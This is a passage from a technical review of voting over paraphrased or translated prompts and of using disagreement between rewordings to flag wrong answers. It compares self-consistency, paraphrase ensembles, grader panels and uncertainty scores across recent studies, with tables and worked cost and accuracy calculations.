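Both studies of small models sampled from an unchanged input, so applying their results to rewordings is an inference. The arithmetic still applies, because Chen and colleagues' model allows each call to use a different wording, and the vote then converges on the most common answer across all the wordings. How often voting does harm may differ, however. If a wrong answer comes from an odd reading of one phrase, rewordings may spread the wrong votes across different answers and let the correct one win. If it comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, the rewordings will probably produce it again, as most did in the financial tests.

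Self-consistency is still a strong baseline despite these results. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared it with seven alternatives, including planning, self-criticism and debate between copies of the model, on three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Most of the alternatives make the model write more text, so self-consistency was allowed to generate as many tokens as the alternative it was compared with. In 36 comparisons on two mathematics benchmarks, the alternative was never reliably better and was reliably worse in ten. With the smallest model, voting over eight answers also beat asking the model to pick the best of them, by 8.0 points on one benchmark and 11.3 on the other, but this gap almost disappeared at 7 billion parameters.

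Mirzaei didn't test rewordings, but the same standard should apply to them. Five rewordings require five calls, plus the compute to write them, and a self-consistency vote over five samples of the original question might have given the same improvement. The gain from rewording is only the accuracy it adds beyond a self-consistency vote that uses the same compute.

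## How much accuracy does voting over rewordings gain?

In the most direct recent test, voting over paraphrases raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points over a single answer, about twice the gain from self-consistency. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs*, ran this test mainly on Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Their procedure has four steps:

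1. Ask the model for k paraphrases of the question in a single call, with the answer options and any instructions about format left unchanged.
2. Have the model answer each paraphrase in a separate call.
3. Extract the final answer from each reply, in this case from inside a tag.
4. Return the most common answer, choosing at random if there is a tie.

One of their examples is a multiple-choice economics question from MMLU that consists only of the words "Tariffs and quotas". The correct option, C, is that they lower the amount of the product sold domestically, and option D is that they raise it. Haiku gave these answers:

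| Version | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| Original: "Tariffs and quotas" | D |
| 1: "Tariffs and quotas:" | D |
| 2: "Which statement accurately describes the effects of tariffs and quotas?" | D |
| 3: "What is the typical consequence of implementing tariffs and quotas on domestic sales?" | C |
| 4: A question about their effect on the quantity sold in the domestic market | C |

Kozodoi and colleagues report that voting corrected this error, with three votes for C and two for D. But the answers they list are three for D and two for C, so the vote would return the wrong answer. Without the original wording, the vote would be tied. The example still shows how a paraphrase can help, since the two paraphrases that produced the correct answer ask specifically about sales, which the original doesn't mention.

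It is also unclear whether the vote normally includes the answer to the original wording. The paper's formula counts only the k paraphrases, while its measure of disagreement counts k + 1 answers. This matters most at k = 2, because two votes are no more accurate on average than one.

### The results for Claude 4.5 Haiku

Kozodoi and colleagues used about 400 questions from each of six benchmarks: MMLU, MMMLU (MMLU translated into 14 languages), MMMU (questions with images), HLE (very hard questions written by experts), Math500 (mathematics problems) and IMDB (film reviews to classify as positive or negative). In every condition, the model reasoned step by step at a temperature of 0.75. For each method and benchmark, they chose k from 2, 4 and 6 using a separate set of questions.

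They compared paraphrases with self-consistency and with character noise, which altered each word with a probability of 5%, up to ten changes per question. The last column gives the share of questions on which the answers were not unanimous at k = 4, without IMDB:

| Method | Average gain over one answer (points) | 95% interval | Questions with disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrases | 1.8 | 0.88 to 2.71 | 27.4% |
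| Character noise | 1.25 | 0.25 to 2.21 | 37.8% |
| Self-consistency | 0.92 | 0.04 to 1.79 | 22.8% |

Over 2,400 questions, these gains come to about 43, 30 and 22 extra correct answers.

Character noise produced the most disagreement but a smaller gain than paraphrases. On Math500, answers disagreed on 38.0% of questions with character noise, compared with 8.3% with paraphrases and 7.4% with self-consistency. Disagreement helps a vote only if the new answers are right often enough to win. Some of the noisy versions probably weren't benign, because swapping a character in a formula can change the correct answer.

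Kozodoi and colleagues also rotated the images in MMMU by up to 3° and changed their brightness and contrast by up to 5%. Accuracy was 66.08% with a single answer. Voting raised it to 68.09% with paraphrased text and 67.59% with altered images, but lowered it to 65.08% when every version altered both. They attribute the loss to accumulated noise, but one point is only about four questions, so the loss could easily be due to chance.

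### Is paraphrasing better than repeating the question?

Paraphrases beat self-consistency by about 0.9 points on average, but the two methods did not always use the same number of answers (k). On MMMLU and HLE, the selected k was six for paraphrases and two for self-consistency, so some of the lead there may come from the extra votes. On Math500 and MMLU, self-consistency had more votes, with six answers to paraphrasing's four. When Kozodoi and colleagues extended the Math500 test to k = 10, paraphrases did best at k = 5, while self-consistency kept improving and had almost caught up by k = 10. Paraphrasing may therefore need fewer calls to reach its best accuracy, but that accuracy may not be much higher than what self-consistency eventually reaches.

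An appendix allows a further check. It gives the standard deviation of each method's scores, which for answers marked 1 or 0 is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the accuracy. Working backwards gives these accuracies:

| Benchmark | One answer | Paraphrases | Character noise | Self-consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLE | 3.0% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| IMDB | 94.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Math500 | 89.6% | 92.2% | 90.9% | 91.9% |
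| MMLU | 87.7% | 89.5% | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| MMMLU | 79.8% | 82.5% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
| MMMU | 66.1% | 68.1% | 67.8% | 67.1% |

The figures for paraphrases reproduce the reported average gain of 1.8 points. But they show paraphrases beating self-consistency on four benchmarks and tying on two, whereas the paper reports wins on five of the six. They also put the lead on Math500 at about a quarter of a point, when the text of the paper gives 1.52. The self-consistency figures in the appendix may come from a different run or a different k. (Kozodoi and colleagues also take the lower standard deviations as evidence that voting reduces variance, but for scores of this kind they only restate the accuracy.)

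Differences of this size are within normal variation. Haiku scored 82.5% on MMMLU with its own paraphrases in the main results but 81.7% in a later comparison, even though the later figure is the best result from three values of k. The lead over self-consistency was statistically significant in a t-test on the benchmark averages, but the intervals in the first table compare each method only with a single answer. All three gains are also measured against the same set of single answers, so if that set happened to score unusually low, all three would be inflated.

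The authors work for Amazon Web Services, which sells access to language models, and they ran the experiments on its platform. They therefore have a commercial interest in methods that use more calls, but they acknowledge that a gain of one or two points may not justify the extra cost.

### Stronger models gain less

On MMMLU, Kozodoi and colleagues repeated the test with two larger models in the Claude 4.5 family:

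| Method | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One answer | 79.75% | 85.50% | 88.25% |
| Self-consistency | 81.00% | 86.75% | 88.25% |
| Character noise | 81.25% | 86.75% | 87.00% |
| Paraphrases | 82.50% | 87.50% | 88.50% |

Paraphrasing raised Opus's score by a net one question out of 400, and character noise lowered it by five. A stronger model has fewer errors left to correct, and it tends to repeat those errors whatever the wording, as the previous section described.

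Having a stronger model write the paraphrases didn't improve accuracy either. Haiku averaged 71.46% when answering Sonnet's paraphrases and 71.12% when answering Opus's, compared with 71.51% when answering its own. So Haiku's gains didn't come from hints in a better model's paraphrases.

The Claude models in this study could write at most 200 words of reasoning, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length, which may gain less from voting. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched a reasoning mode on and off in the same models and collected 74,944 answers on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on, and matching errors are harder to outvote. Althoubi repeated the original questions without rewording them, so rewording might still make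 some of these wrong answers differ.

### Earlier results depend on the quality of the versions

A plain vote over prompts did not reliably improve accuracy in the 2022 paper *Ask Me Anything*. Arora, Narayan and colleagues gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, five prompts that differed only in their solved examples. Compared with the average prompt, a majority vote gained 2.2 points on one test of whether a passage supports a statement and lost 2 points on another. The prompts often failed on the same questions.

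Changing the form of the question helped far more. On the first of those tests, accuracy was 22.0% when the answer had to be one of a few fixed labels and 83.3% when the prompt was an ordinary question. Arora and colleagues combined better formats with a weighted vote, using patterns of agreement among the answers to estimate how accurate each prompt was and which prompts shared errors. Their full method scored 10.2 points higher on average than a standard prompt with solved examples. Weighting improved on a plain vote by as much as 8.7 points, but much of the overall gain probably came from the formats.

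Voting can lower accuracy when the paraphrases are poor. In *Test-time Augmentation for Factual Probing*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2023) tested seven T5-family models on 12,500 facts. They made 29 variants of each question by swapping in synonyms, translating it into another language and back, or deleting common words, then added up each answer's probabilities over the original and its variants. Accuracy rose for three models and fell for the other four.

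One question asked where the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer is buried. The original wording got the correct answer, Heidelberg, but among the 30 versions "Erlangen, Germany" appeared seven times and Heidelberg four. Some versions lost the question's meaning, such as "Accordingly is Hans-Georg Gadamer buried?" and "Where are the goodly places?" When Kamoda and colleagues had GPT-3 write the paraphrases and removed one type of fact that was hard to paraphrase, three of the four T5 models they retested gained accuracy, but the largest, T5-11B, still did worse.

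Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Paraphrase and Solve*, made a fairer comparison with self-consistency. They sampled 40 answers to each mathematics problem in every condition and varied only how many paraphrases shared those answers. They call the method SCoP. With GPT-3.5 writing and answering its own paraphrases, the results were:

| Benchmark | 40 answers to the original | 40 answers to one paraphrase | 5 answers to each of 8 paraphrases |
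| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 76.3% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 66.9% | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| MATH | 59.0% | 55.0% | 59.5% |
| MMLU mathematics | 52.8% | 48.4% | 55.6% |

A single paraphrase did worse than the original on all four benchmarks, but eight paraphrases together did better. Zhou and colleagues found that helpful paraphrases tended to concentrate the answers on the correct one, while harmful ones mostly scattered them, which probably explains the gain. Suppose one paraphrase gets the correct answer nine times out of ten, and another gets it only twice, with eight different wrong answers. The correct answer then has 11 of the 20 votes, and no wrong answer has more than two. If the second paraphrase had produced the same wrong answer eight times, it would have cancelled most of the correct answer's lead from the first.

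These gains are on top of self-consistency and range from 0.5 to 3 points. With about 300 questions per benchmark, a 3-point gain is about nine questions, so the individual results are uncertain, although all four are gains. GPT-4 gained 2 to 4 points on three benchmarks and nothing on GSM8K, where it was already at 98%. The GPT-4 test used only 100 questions per benchmark and a version of SCoP that shows the model examples of paraphrases known to help. This version requires problems with known answers.

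Plain voting did nothing for a model that classified customer requests. Yadav, Tang and Srinivasan (2024), in *Paraphrase and Aggregate with Large Language Models for Minimizing Intent Classification Errors*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to assign requests to categories, with 150 categories in one dataset, CLINC, and 38 in the other, Banking. They report F1, a score that combines the share of a category's requests the model finds with the share of its assignments to that category that are correct:

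| Method | CLINC | Banking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One answer | 96.29 | 94.04 |
| Self-consistency (varying temperature) | 96.18 | 93.62 |
| Vote over the original and five paraphrases | 96.28 | 93.52 |
| The same vote, only when the first answer has low confidence | 96.32 | 94.42 |
| Trained model combines the answers, only when confidence is low | 97.13 | 94.94 |

The last method, PAG-LLM, removed 22.7% of the errors on CLINC and 15.1% on Banking. Its combining model takes the original request, the paraphrases, and the answers with their confidence levels as input. That model was trained on labelled examples, so some of the improvement may come from the training.

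Voting also raised the accuracy of open models on mathematics. Lai, Zhang and Nissim (2025), in *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, tested 12 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, taking a vote over the answers to the original question and four rewritten versions. Voting was more accurate than a single answer to the original question for every model, with average gains of 2.9 points on GSM8K and 6.4 on MATH500. But their main results don't include a comparison with self-consistency, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from rewriting and how much from having five answers.

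A few bad versions can also make the vote less accurate than the best version alone. On MATH500, Qwen2.5 72B scored 63.2% on the original questions, 67.0% with the vote, and 74.0% when it rewrote and solved each problem in the same reply. Two of the other settings scored below 24%, and their wrong answers evidently made the vote wrong on some questions that the best setting answered correctly.

### Translation as a source of versions

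Translating a question changes its wording more thoroughly than paraphrasing does. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency*, gave three small models Chinese mathematics problems in Chinese and in English and combined the answers in one vote. They report gains of 6.0 to 9.5 points over self-consistency. Those gains are relative to each model's weaker language, however, and the gains over the stronger one are much smaller:

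| Model | Self-consistency, Chinese | Self-consistency, English | Both languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 85.8% | 77.3% | 86.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 83.8% | 87.5% | 90.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82.7% | 77.5% | 83.5% |

A developer who knows which language a model handles better would therefore gain only 0.8 to 2.8 points by adding the other.

Adding more languages has mixed effects. On MGSM, a set of 250 school arithmetic problems in 11 languages, Gemma's accuracy peaked at 92.0% after 24 votes and then stayed between 90.4% and 91.6% up to 110 votes. Yu and colleagues tried every combination of languages and found that the best group of six averaged 92.1%, compared with 91.3% for all 11. They chose that group by its accuracy on the same 250 problems, so it would probably score lower on new ones.

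Lai and colleagues also used MGSM, taking a vote over one answer in each language. For most of their models, the vote was more accurate than answering in English, by up to 4.8 points. It raised Phi-3 7B's accuracy from 89.2% to 91.2%, even though the model scored only 14.0% in Swahili and 5.2% in Telugu, which suggests that its errors in those languages were scattered across different wrong answers. But the vote lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 78.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 85.6% to 84.0% for Ministral 8B. The English baseline was usually a single answer, so self-consistency in English might have matched some of the gains.

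### What does an extra correct answer cost?

With k paraphrases, voting requires k answers and one call to write the paraphrases, which is k more calls than a single answer. If g is the gain in accuracy as a fraction, each extra correct answer costs k/g calls. For k = 4 and a gain of 1.8 points:

| | One answer | Vote over four paraphrases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Calls | 1,000 | 5,000 |
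| Extra correct answers | | 18 |
| Extra calls per extra correct answer | | 4,000/18 ≈ 222 |

At a hypothetical price of one cent per call, each extra correct answer costs $2.22. That may be well worth paying for a legal question but is far too much for sorting film reviews. Self-consistency needs no call for paraphrasing, so four samples take three extra calls. With a gain of 0.92 points, that is 3/0.0092, or about 326 calls per extra correct answer. Kozodoi and colleagues, using the k selected for each benchmark, estimate that paraphrasing gives about 1.5 times as much accuracy per dollar as self-consistency.

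Calling a stronger model once may be cheaper than voting over paraphrases. On MMMLU, Haiku reached 82.5% with six paraphrases, which take seven calls in all, while a single call to Opus reached 88.25%, nearly six points higher. Kozodoi and colleagues found that Sonnet and Opus cost three to five times as much as Haiku for writing paraphrases. If the ratio is similar for answering questions, one Opus call costs less than seven Haiku calls. Voting over paraphrases is more attractive when a developer can't switch to a stronger model, for example because the data must stay on the company's own computers.

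Voting only on uncertain questions takes less computation. In the CLINC test, only 32% of requests fell below the confidence threshold, so Yadav and colleagues needed an average of 1 + 0.32 × 5 = 2.6 classifications per request, instead of the six it would take to vote on every request. This requires confidence scores that are low when the model is likely to be wrong. Another option is to stop as soon as two different approaches agree. In *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026), Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues have the model solve each problem once in words and once by writing a program. They report that two samples were enough for 78.6% of tasks.

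### Combining longer answers and actions

Voting requires a way to tell whether two answers are the same. For multiple-choice questions, software can compare letters. For mathematics, it also has to recognise that 1/2 and 0.5 are equal, which Kozodoi and colleagues handled with an algebra program. Open answers may need a step that assigns them to categories. In one of Arora and colleagues' tests, the model called a document a "journal" when the correct category was "written work". Asking the model to map its answer to a valid category contributed to gains of 33.3 and 11.1 points on two datasets.

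Voting can fail even with short answers if they are free text. In an example from CLINC, Yadav and colleagues' classifier gave six different answers to six versions of a question about why humans exist. Only one, "meaning_of_life", was a valid category. A vote would have tied, but the trained combining model chose the valid answer. In *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) also replace the vote with a small trained model, which ranks the candidates by frequency, similarity in meaning and consistency of reasoning. They report better accuracy than self-consistency with the same amount of computation.

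For ratings, a median often makes more sense than a vote. If five answers are 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5 stars, the most common rating is 1 but the median is 3. In *Stable LLM Ensemble*, Niimi (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B rate each of 1,000 restaurant reviews five times, varying the solved example in the prompt and the random seed, and took the median rating. In the best setup, one of the five prompts was right only 27.5% of the time, but the median was right 76.2% of the time, slightly more often than the best single prompt (75.6%).

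Voting is harder for summaries, letters and long explanations, because two good ones rarely share the same text. Yu and colleagues suggest grouping answers by meaning and returning the one closest to the centre of the largest group, or asking a language model to decide, but they tested their method only on mathematics. Software that compares meaning may also rate two medical answers as almost identical when they differ only in whether the dose is 5 mg or 50 mg. A long answer contains many separate claims, so the most typical answer can still include a mistake that most of the others avoid.

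Agents pose another problem because their actions have effects. If an agent receives five versions of "book me a flight to Rome" and carries out each one, the user may end up with five tickets. Voting on each action before the agent takes it could prevent this, but a 30-step task with four paraphrases per step would require about 150 calls, with one call per step to write the paraphrases and four to answer them. Voting at each step may also combine incompatible plans. For example, an agent could fix a program either by renaming a function everywhere it appears or by keeping the old name and changing something else. If the first vote favors renaming and a later one favors the other plan, the program will still call a function that no longer exists.

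## Can disagreement between rewordings expose wrong answers?

A developer can also use the answers to several rewordings as a warning. Software measures how far the answers agree and returns one only if agreement is high. Otherwise it passes the question to a person or a stronger model, or declines to answer. This is selective answering, and it has four steps:

1. Collect answers to several versions of the question, as for a vote.
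2. Calculate an agreement score, such as the share of answers that match the most common one.
3. Compare the score with a threshold, which the developer sets using questions with known answers.
4. Return the most common answer if the score reaches the threshold, and hold it back if not.

### An example with 100 questions

Suppose that a model answers 100 questions in five versions each. These numbers are invented:

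| Agreement | Questions | Correct | Share answered if this is the threshold | Accuracy on those answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 of 5 | 50 | 47 | 50% | 94.0% |
| 4 of 5 | 20 | 15 | 70% | 88.6% |
| 3 of 5 | 15 | 8 | 85% | 82.4% |
| 2 of 5 | 15 | 4 | 100% | 74.0% |

Requiring all five answers to agree raises accuracy from 74% to 94% but halves coverage, the share of questions answered. This requirement holds back 23 wrong answers and 27 correct ones, and lets through three wrong answers because all five versions agreed on them.

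The best threshold depends on how much a wrong answer costs compared with asking a person. If it costs ten times as much, requiring full agreement is cheapest. If it costs twice as much, a threshold of three out of five is slightly cheaper than the others.

Two other measures evaluate the score itself. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC, called AUC earlier) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. In the example it is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

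Calibration error is the average gap between the score, read as a confidence, and actual accuracy. When all five answers agree, the confidence is 100% but accuracy is 94%, a gap of 6 points. The gaps in the other rows are 5, 6.7 and 13.3 points. The average, weighted by the number of questions in each row, is 7 points.

A score can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated. Halving every score, for example, would leave the AUROC at 0.83 but make the stated confidence far too low. Good ranking is enough to decide which answers to hold back, but calibration matters if the software shows users a figure such as "80% certain".

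A cutoff set on one group of wordings may not suit another. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) addresses this problem in theory, using conformal prediction, a method that sets a cutoff with a guaranteed error rate from questions with known answers. The paper proves that scores computed from paraphrases follow the same distribution for reworded questions as for the originals, so the same cutoff remains valid. The proof assumes that a paraphrasing program produces the same range of paraphrases whichever version of a question it starts from. Real programs probably meet this condition only roughly, because they tend to keep some of the words they receive.

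### How much does repeated sampling already reveal?

Several answers are more informative than one because a single answer often shows no sign that it might be wrong. Bahuguna had Qwen2.5 7B reason through each GPQA Diamond question 64 times and recorded the probability of each answer letter. Even when an answer differed from the model's most common answer to that question, the model typically gave the letter it wrote at least 700 million times the probability of the next-best letter. The reasoning had probably settled the answer before the model wrote the letter, so the uncertainty was visible only when comparing several attempts.

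Repeating one wording at a temperature above 0 can show this doubt without paraphrases. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, tested 24 methods that need only a model's replies, using four models including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. When the models reasoned and then stated their confidence, combining five replies instead of using one raised the average AUROC on three sets of open questions from 0.72 to 0.81 and cut the average calibration error from 23.5 points to 12.1.

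Combining replies can also make calibration worse. GPT-5-mini was right about 95% of the time on CoQA, a set of questions about passages, but combining its replies raised its calibration error from 1.0 to 10.8 points. Wang and Zhang suggest that a few inconsistent replies lowered the combined confidence below the model's accuracy.

### What does rewording add?

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, compared rewording with repeated sampling under a fixed number of calls. They gave GPT-3.5 1,000 questions from each of two factual datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and divided the calls among different numbers of paraphrases. To score disagreement, they turned each answer into a vector and added up the variance of its coordinates. The table gives the AUROC:

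| Calls | Wordings | Answers per wording | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.790 | 0.668 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 0.849 | 0.696 |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 0.835 | 0.692 |
| 12 | 4 | 3 | 0.874 | 0.711 |
| 12 | 6 | 2 | 0.864 | 0.720 |

Cox and colleagues found that one answer to each of six paraphrases gave an AUROC at least as high as 12 answers to one wording. They call these figures calibration, but AUROC measures only ranking. Raising the temperature also improved AUROC but, unlike paraphrasing, lowered accuracy.

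The benefit depended on how the model was trained. Llama 2 7B comes as a base model, trained only to continue text, and a chat model, also trained on people's ratings of its replies. With 12 calls on TriviaQA, using six wordings instead of one raised the chat model's AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836, but the base model's only from 0.875 to 0.881. Training on ratings can narrow the range of answers a model gives, so repeated samples may agree even when they are wrong.

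With two paraphrases and six answers to each, variance between paraphrases made up 38.0% of the score's total variance for the chat model and 34.0% for the base model. Cox and colleagues calculate that chance alone would give about 16.7%, because averages of six answers differ a little even when the wording has no effect. Both models were sensitive to wording, the chat model slightly more so. All the models in this study are old, and newer ones may benefit less.

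More recent evidence confirms that rewording causes disagreement beyond what repetition does. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' replies, measures this as

excess = consistency rate − robustness rate

The consistency rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the same prompt is sent twice, and the robustness rate is the share that stay the same after a perturbation. If a grader repeats 95% of its verdicts but keeps only 88% after rewording, rewording adds 7 percentage points of disagreement. *JudgeSense* applied a similar baseline to 25 graders and found that rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the task with graded ratings and by at most 0.057 on the others. In voting tests by Kozodoi and colleagues, paraphrases also caused more disagreement than repeated sampling. This extra disagreement is a useful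 warning only if it occurs mostly on wrong answers.

### Methods that weight the rewordings

An older method, *SPUQ* (2024), changes both the prompt and the sampling temperature. It then compares the original answer, y₀, with the answers y₁ to y_M from the changed prompts x₁ to x_M:

confidence = Σ s(y₀, yᵢ) · s(x₀, xᵢ) / Σ s(x₀, xᵢ)

Here s measures similarity, so prompts closer to the original count for more. Suppose three rewordings have similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 to the original question. The first two produce the same answer as the original and the third produces an unrelated answer, so the answer similarities are 1, 1 and 0. The confidence is 1.8/2.4 = 0.75, compared with 0.67 if all three counted equally. CAPE, a related method, combines augmented prompts to improve calibration.

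In Wang and Zhang's comparison, SPUQ's AUROC was competitive but not among the best. SPUQ used the original question and four rewordings, while the methods that sampled one wording used five answers. Its lower ranking may come from how it compares answers rather than from rewording. SPUQ uses the cosine similarity of the answers' vectors, which can be high for two sentences that give different dates. The best sampling methods used a separate model to judge whether one answer implies or contradicts another. Cox and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same score however they divided the calls.

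Inverse-Entropy, another rewording method in the comparison, checks whether similar questions produce similar answers. It had a weaker AUROC but relatively good calibration. Wang and Zhang also describe DiverseAgentEntropy, which they did not test. It gives each reworded question to a separate copy of the model and has the copies discuss their answers in pairs. A copy that changes its answer q times in T rounds gets a weight proportional to T − q + 1. With four rounds, a copy that never changes its answer has five times the weight of one that changes it every round. This weighting would favour a copy that keeps the same wrong answer throughout.

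### When every version gets the same wrong answer

The main objection to all these scores is that a model can make the same mistake in every version. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this with repeated samples of one wording. They call a wrong answer self-consistent if the answer at temperature 0 and 15 further samples all have the same meaning. For each of four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, they combined correct answers with self-consistent errors in one test set and with errors that varied in another.

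Semantic entropy, a widely used score, groups answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread across the groups. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for varying errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. Much of this drop follows from the definition, because an error with no variation gets the best possible agreement score. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because some correct answers vary a little. But other methods, including classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors, also did worse on self-consistent errors, so the problem is not limited to agreement scores.

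Tan and colleagues also counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Varying errors were much rarer in larger models, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Checking for disagreement may therefore expose a smaller share of a larger model's mistakes, even though the model makes fewer mistakes in total.

Rewording might expose some errors that repeated sampling can't, but the available evidence suggests that it would miss many. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, the study of financial questions described earlier, roughly 47% of errors were the same in every variant, so no agreement threshold could have caught them.

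The damage depends on how often the model is confidently wrong. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tested models that choose the better of two replies, and swapped the order of the replies to see whether the verdict changed. From its figures one can work out what would happen if software accepted only the verdicts that stayed the same:

| Model | Share accepted | Accuracy on those accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
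| GPT-4o-mini | 80.9% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o | 87.3% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.5% | 93.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.7% | 96.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.9% | 98.3% |

If ties are impossible, exactly one of two conflicting verdicts is right, so half of GPT-4o-mini's conflicting verdicts were correct and its accuracy without the check was about 71%. Withholding the conflicting verdicts, a fifth of the total, raised accuracy by only about five points, because the model was consistently wrong on another fifth.

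Agreement was an even weaker sign of correctness on Bahuguna's difficult science questions. Among the questions with the highest agreement, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5 7B and 28.6% for Llama 3 8B, which did better on questions with low agreement. Bahuguna also tried accepting the most common of eight answers if at least 75% of them agreed, and otherwise voting over 64 answers. For Qwen, this cut the number of samples by 37% and left accuracy almost unchanged (36.8% instead of 36.9%). Agreement can therefore save computation on questions where more votes wouldn't help, but it is poor evidence that the answers are right.

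### Would a second model catch the mistake?

A different model may not share the first one's misconceptions. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. This is encouraging, but the figure leaves out questions where Llama made the same error only some of the time. It should also be compared with how often Llama makes self-consistent errors on other questions.

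They gave the second model the question and the first model's answer, then used a small classifier to check the second model's internal vectors for signs of an error. The final score combines this classifier's output with that of a similar classifier for the first model. When they trained the classifiers on one dataset and tested them on another, adding the second model raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors by 0.05 to 0.10.

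In one test, Llama 3.1 70B checked answers from Qwen2.5 7B. Qwen's classifier had an AUROC of 0.825, Llama's had 0.874, and the two combined had 0.879. Almost all the useful information came from the larger model, which could have answered the questions itself. The method also requires access to internal vectors, which companies don't usually provide for commercial models.

Research on panels of grading models is less encouraging. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten graders. Under the formula for correlated votes given earlier, ten such graders are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate graders, even when they came from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39, and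 its nine graders were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones.

All nine graders were right on 290 of 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. Accepting only unanimous verdicts would give an error rate of up to 51/341, or 15%. The rate would be lower if graders gave different wrong verdicts on some of the 51 items, since those items would not be accepted.

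Errors that one model makes with high confidence may be especially likely to recur in other models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 confident errors by a specialised grading model. The median grade from three general language models repeated 73 of them, so comparing against that median would have exposed only 11.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, give each verdict of a panel of graders a risk score. The score combines how close the verdict was, how far each grader departs from what the others would predict, and sensitivity to changes such as reordering the answers. On MMLU, 17 graders voting together were wrong on 23.0% of items, but on only 6.2% of the half with the lowest risk scores. When the best simpler score was used to pick the half, they were wrong on 7.9%.

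The number of recorded verdicts shows that each grader saw each MMLU item only once, so perturbations played no part in that result. On Chatbot Arena, which records people's preferences between two replies, each grader saw two versions of every item. The error rate fell from 34.3% overall to 19.5% in the safer half, compared with 22.2% for the best simpler score. But the sensitivity measure applies the same typical shift to every item instead of checking whether that item's verdict changed. It therefore mostly identifies close decisions, so the improvement is weak evidence for testing each question in several versions.

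### Ambiguous questions need a different response

A model may answer rewordings of a question differently because the question is ambiguous, even when it has the relevant knowledge. For example, a model that knows every defensible answer to "Who won the World Cup in 2023?" may answer "Spain" to one wording and "South Africa" to another. The same model might guess London, then Geneva, then Paris when asked where an obscure eighteenth-century clockmaker was born. Both questions could have the same agreement score, but the model should ask the user which sport they mean in the first case and look up the answer in the second.

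One way to tell an ambiguous question from one the model can't answer is to write clarified versions of the question, each with a single reading, and sample several answers to each. If the answers agree within each version but differ between versions, the question is ambiguous. If they vary within each version, the model probably doesn't know the answer. Hou and colleagues proposed an approach of this kind in 2023, called input clarification ensembling, which Cox and colleagues cite as a way to detect ambiguity.

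Entropy can measure the difference. It is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each answer, so it is 0 if all the answers are the same and 1.58 bits if three answers are equally common. Total entropy is the average within the clarified versions plus the part that comes from differences between them. With three clarified versions of each question, an invented example might give:

| Question | Answers to the clarified versions | Entropy within versions | Entropy between versions |
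| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World Cup winner | Always Spain for women's football, Australia for men's cricket and South Africa for men's rugby | 0 | 1.58 |
| Clockmaker's birthplace | London, Geneva and Paris equally often for every version | 1.58 | 0 |

Ordinary paraphrases can't replace the clarified versions. A faithful paraphrase keeps the ambiguity, so the model may still interpret the question in different ways. When the model is guessing, its answer may also change with the wording. The variance between paraphrases can therefore be high for both kinds of question.

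Paraphrasing can even hide ambiguity. If the paraphrasing model rewrites the question as five versions about women's football, all five answers may be "Spain", giving a perfect agreement score even if the user meant rugby. Also sampling a few answers to the original wording may reveal the other readings.

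## Can the effect of input noise be corrected without retraining?

If a change to the prompt shifts a model's scores in the same direction on most questions, software can estimate the shift and subtract it. Voting over reworded prompts can't remove a shift that they all share. The simplest corrections adjust only the model's output, while a more recent method applies the correction inside the model.

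### Estimating the bias from a blank question

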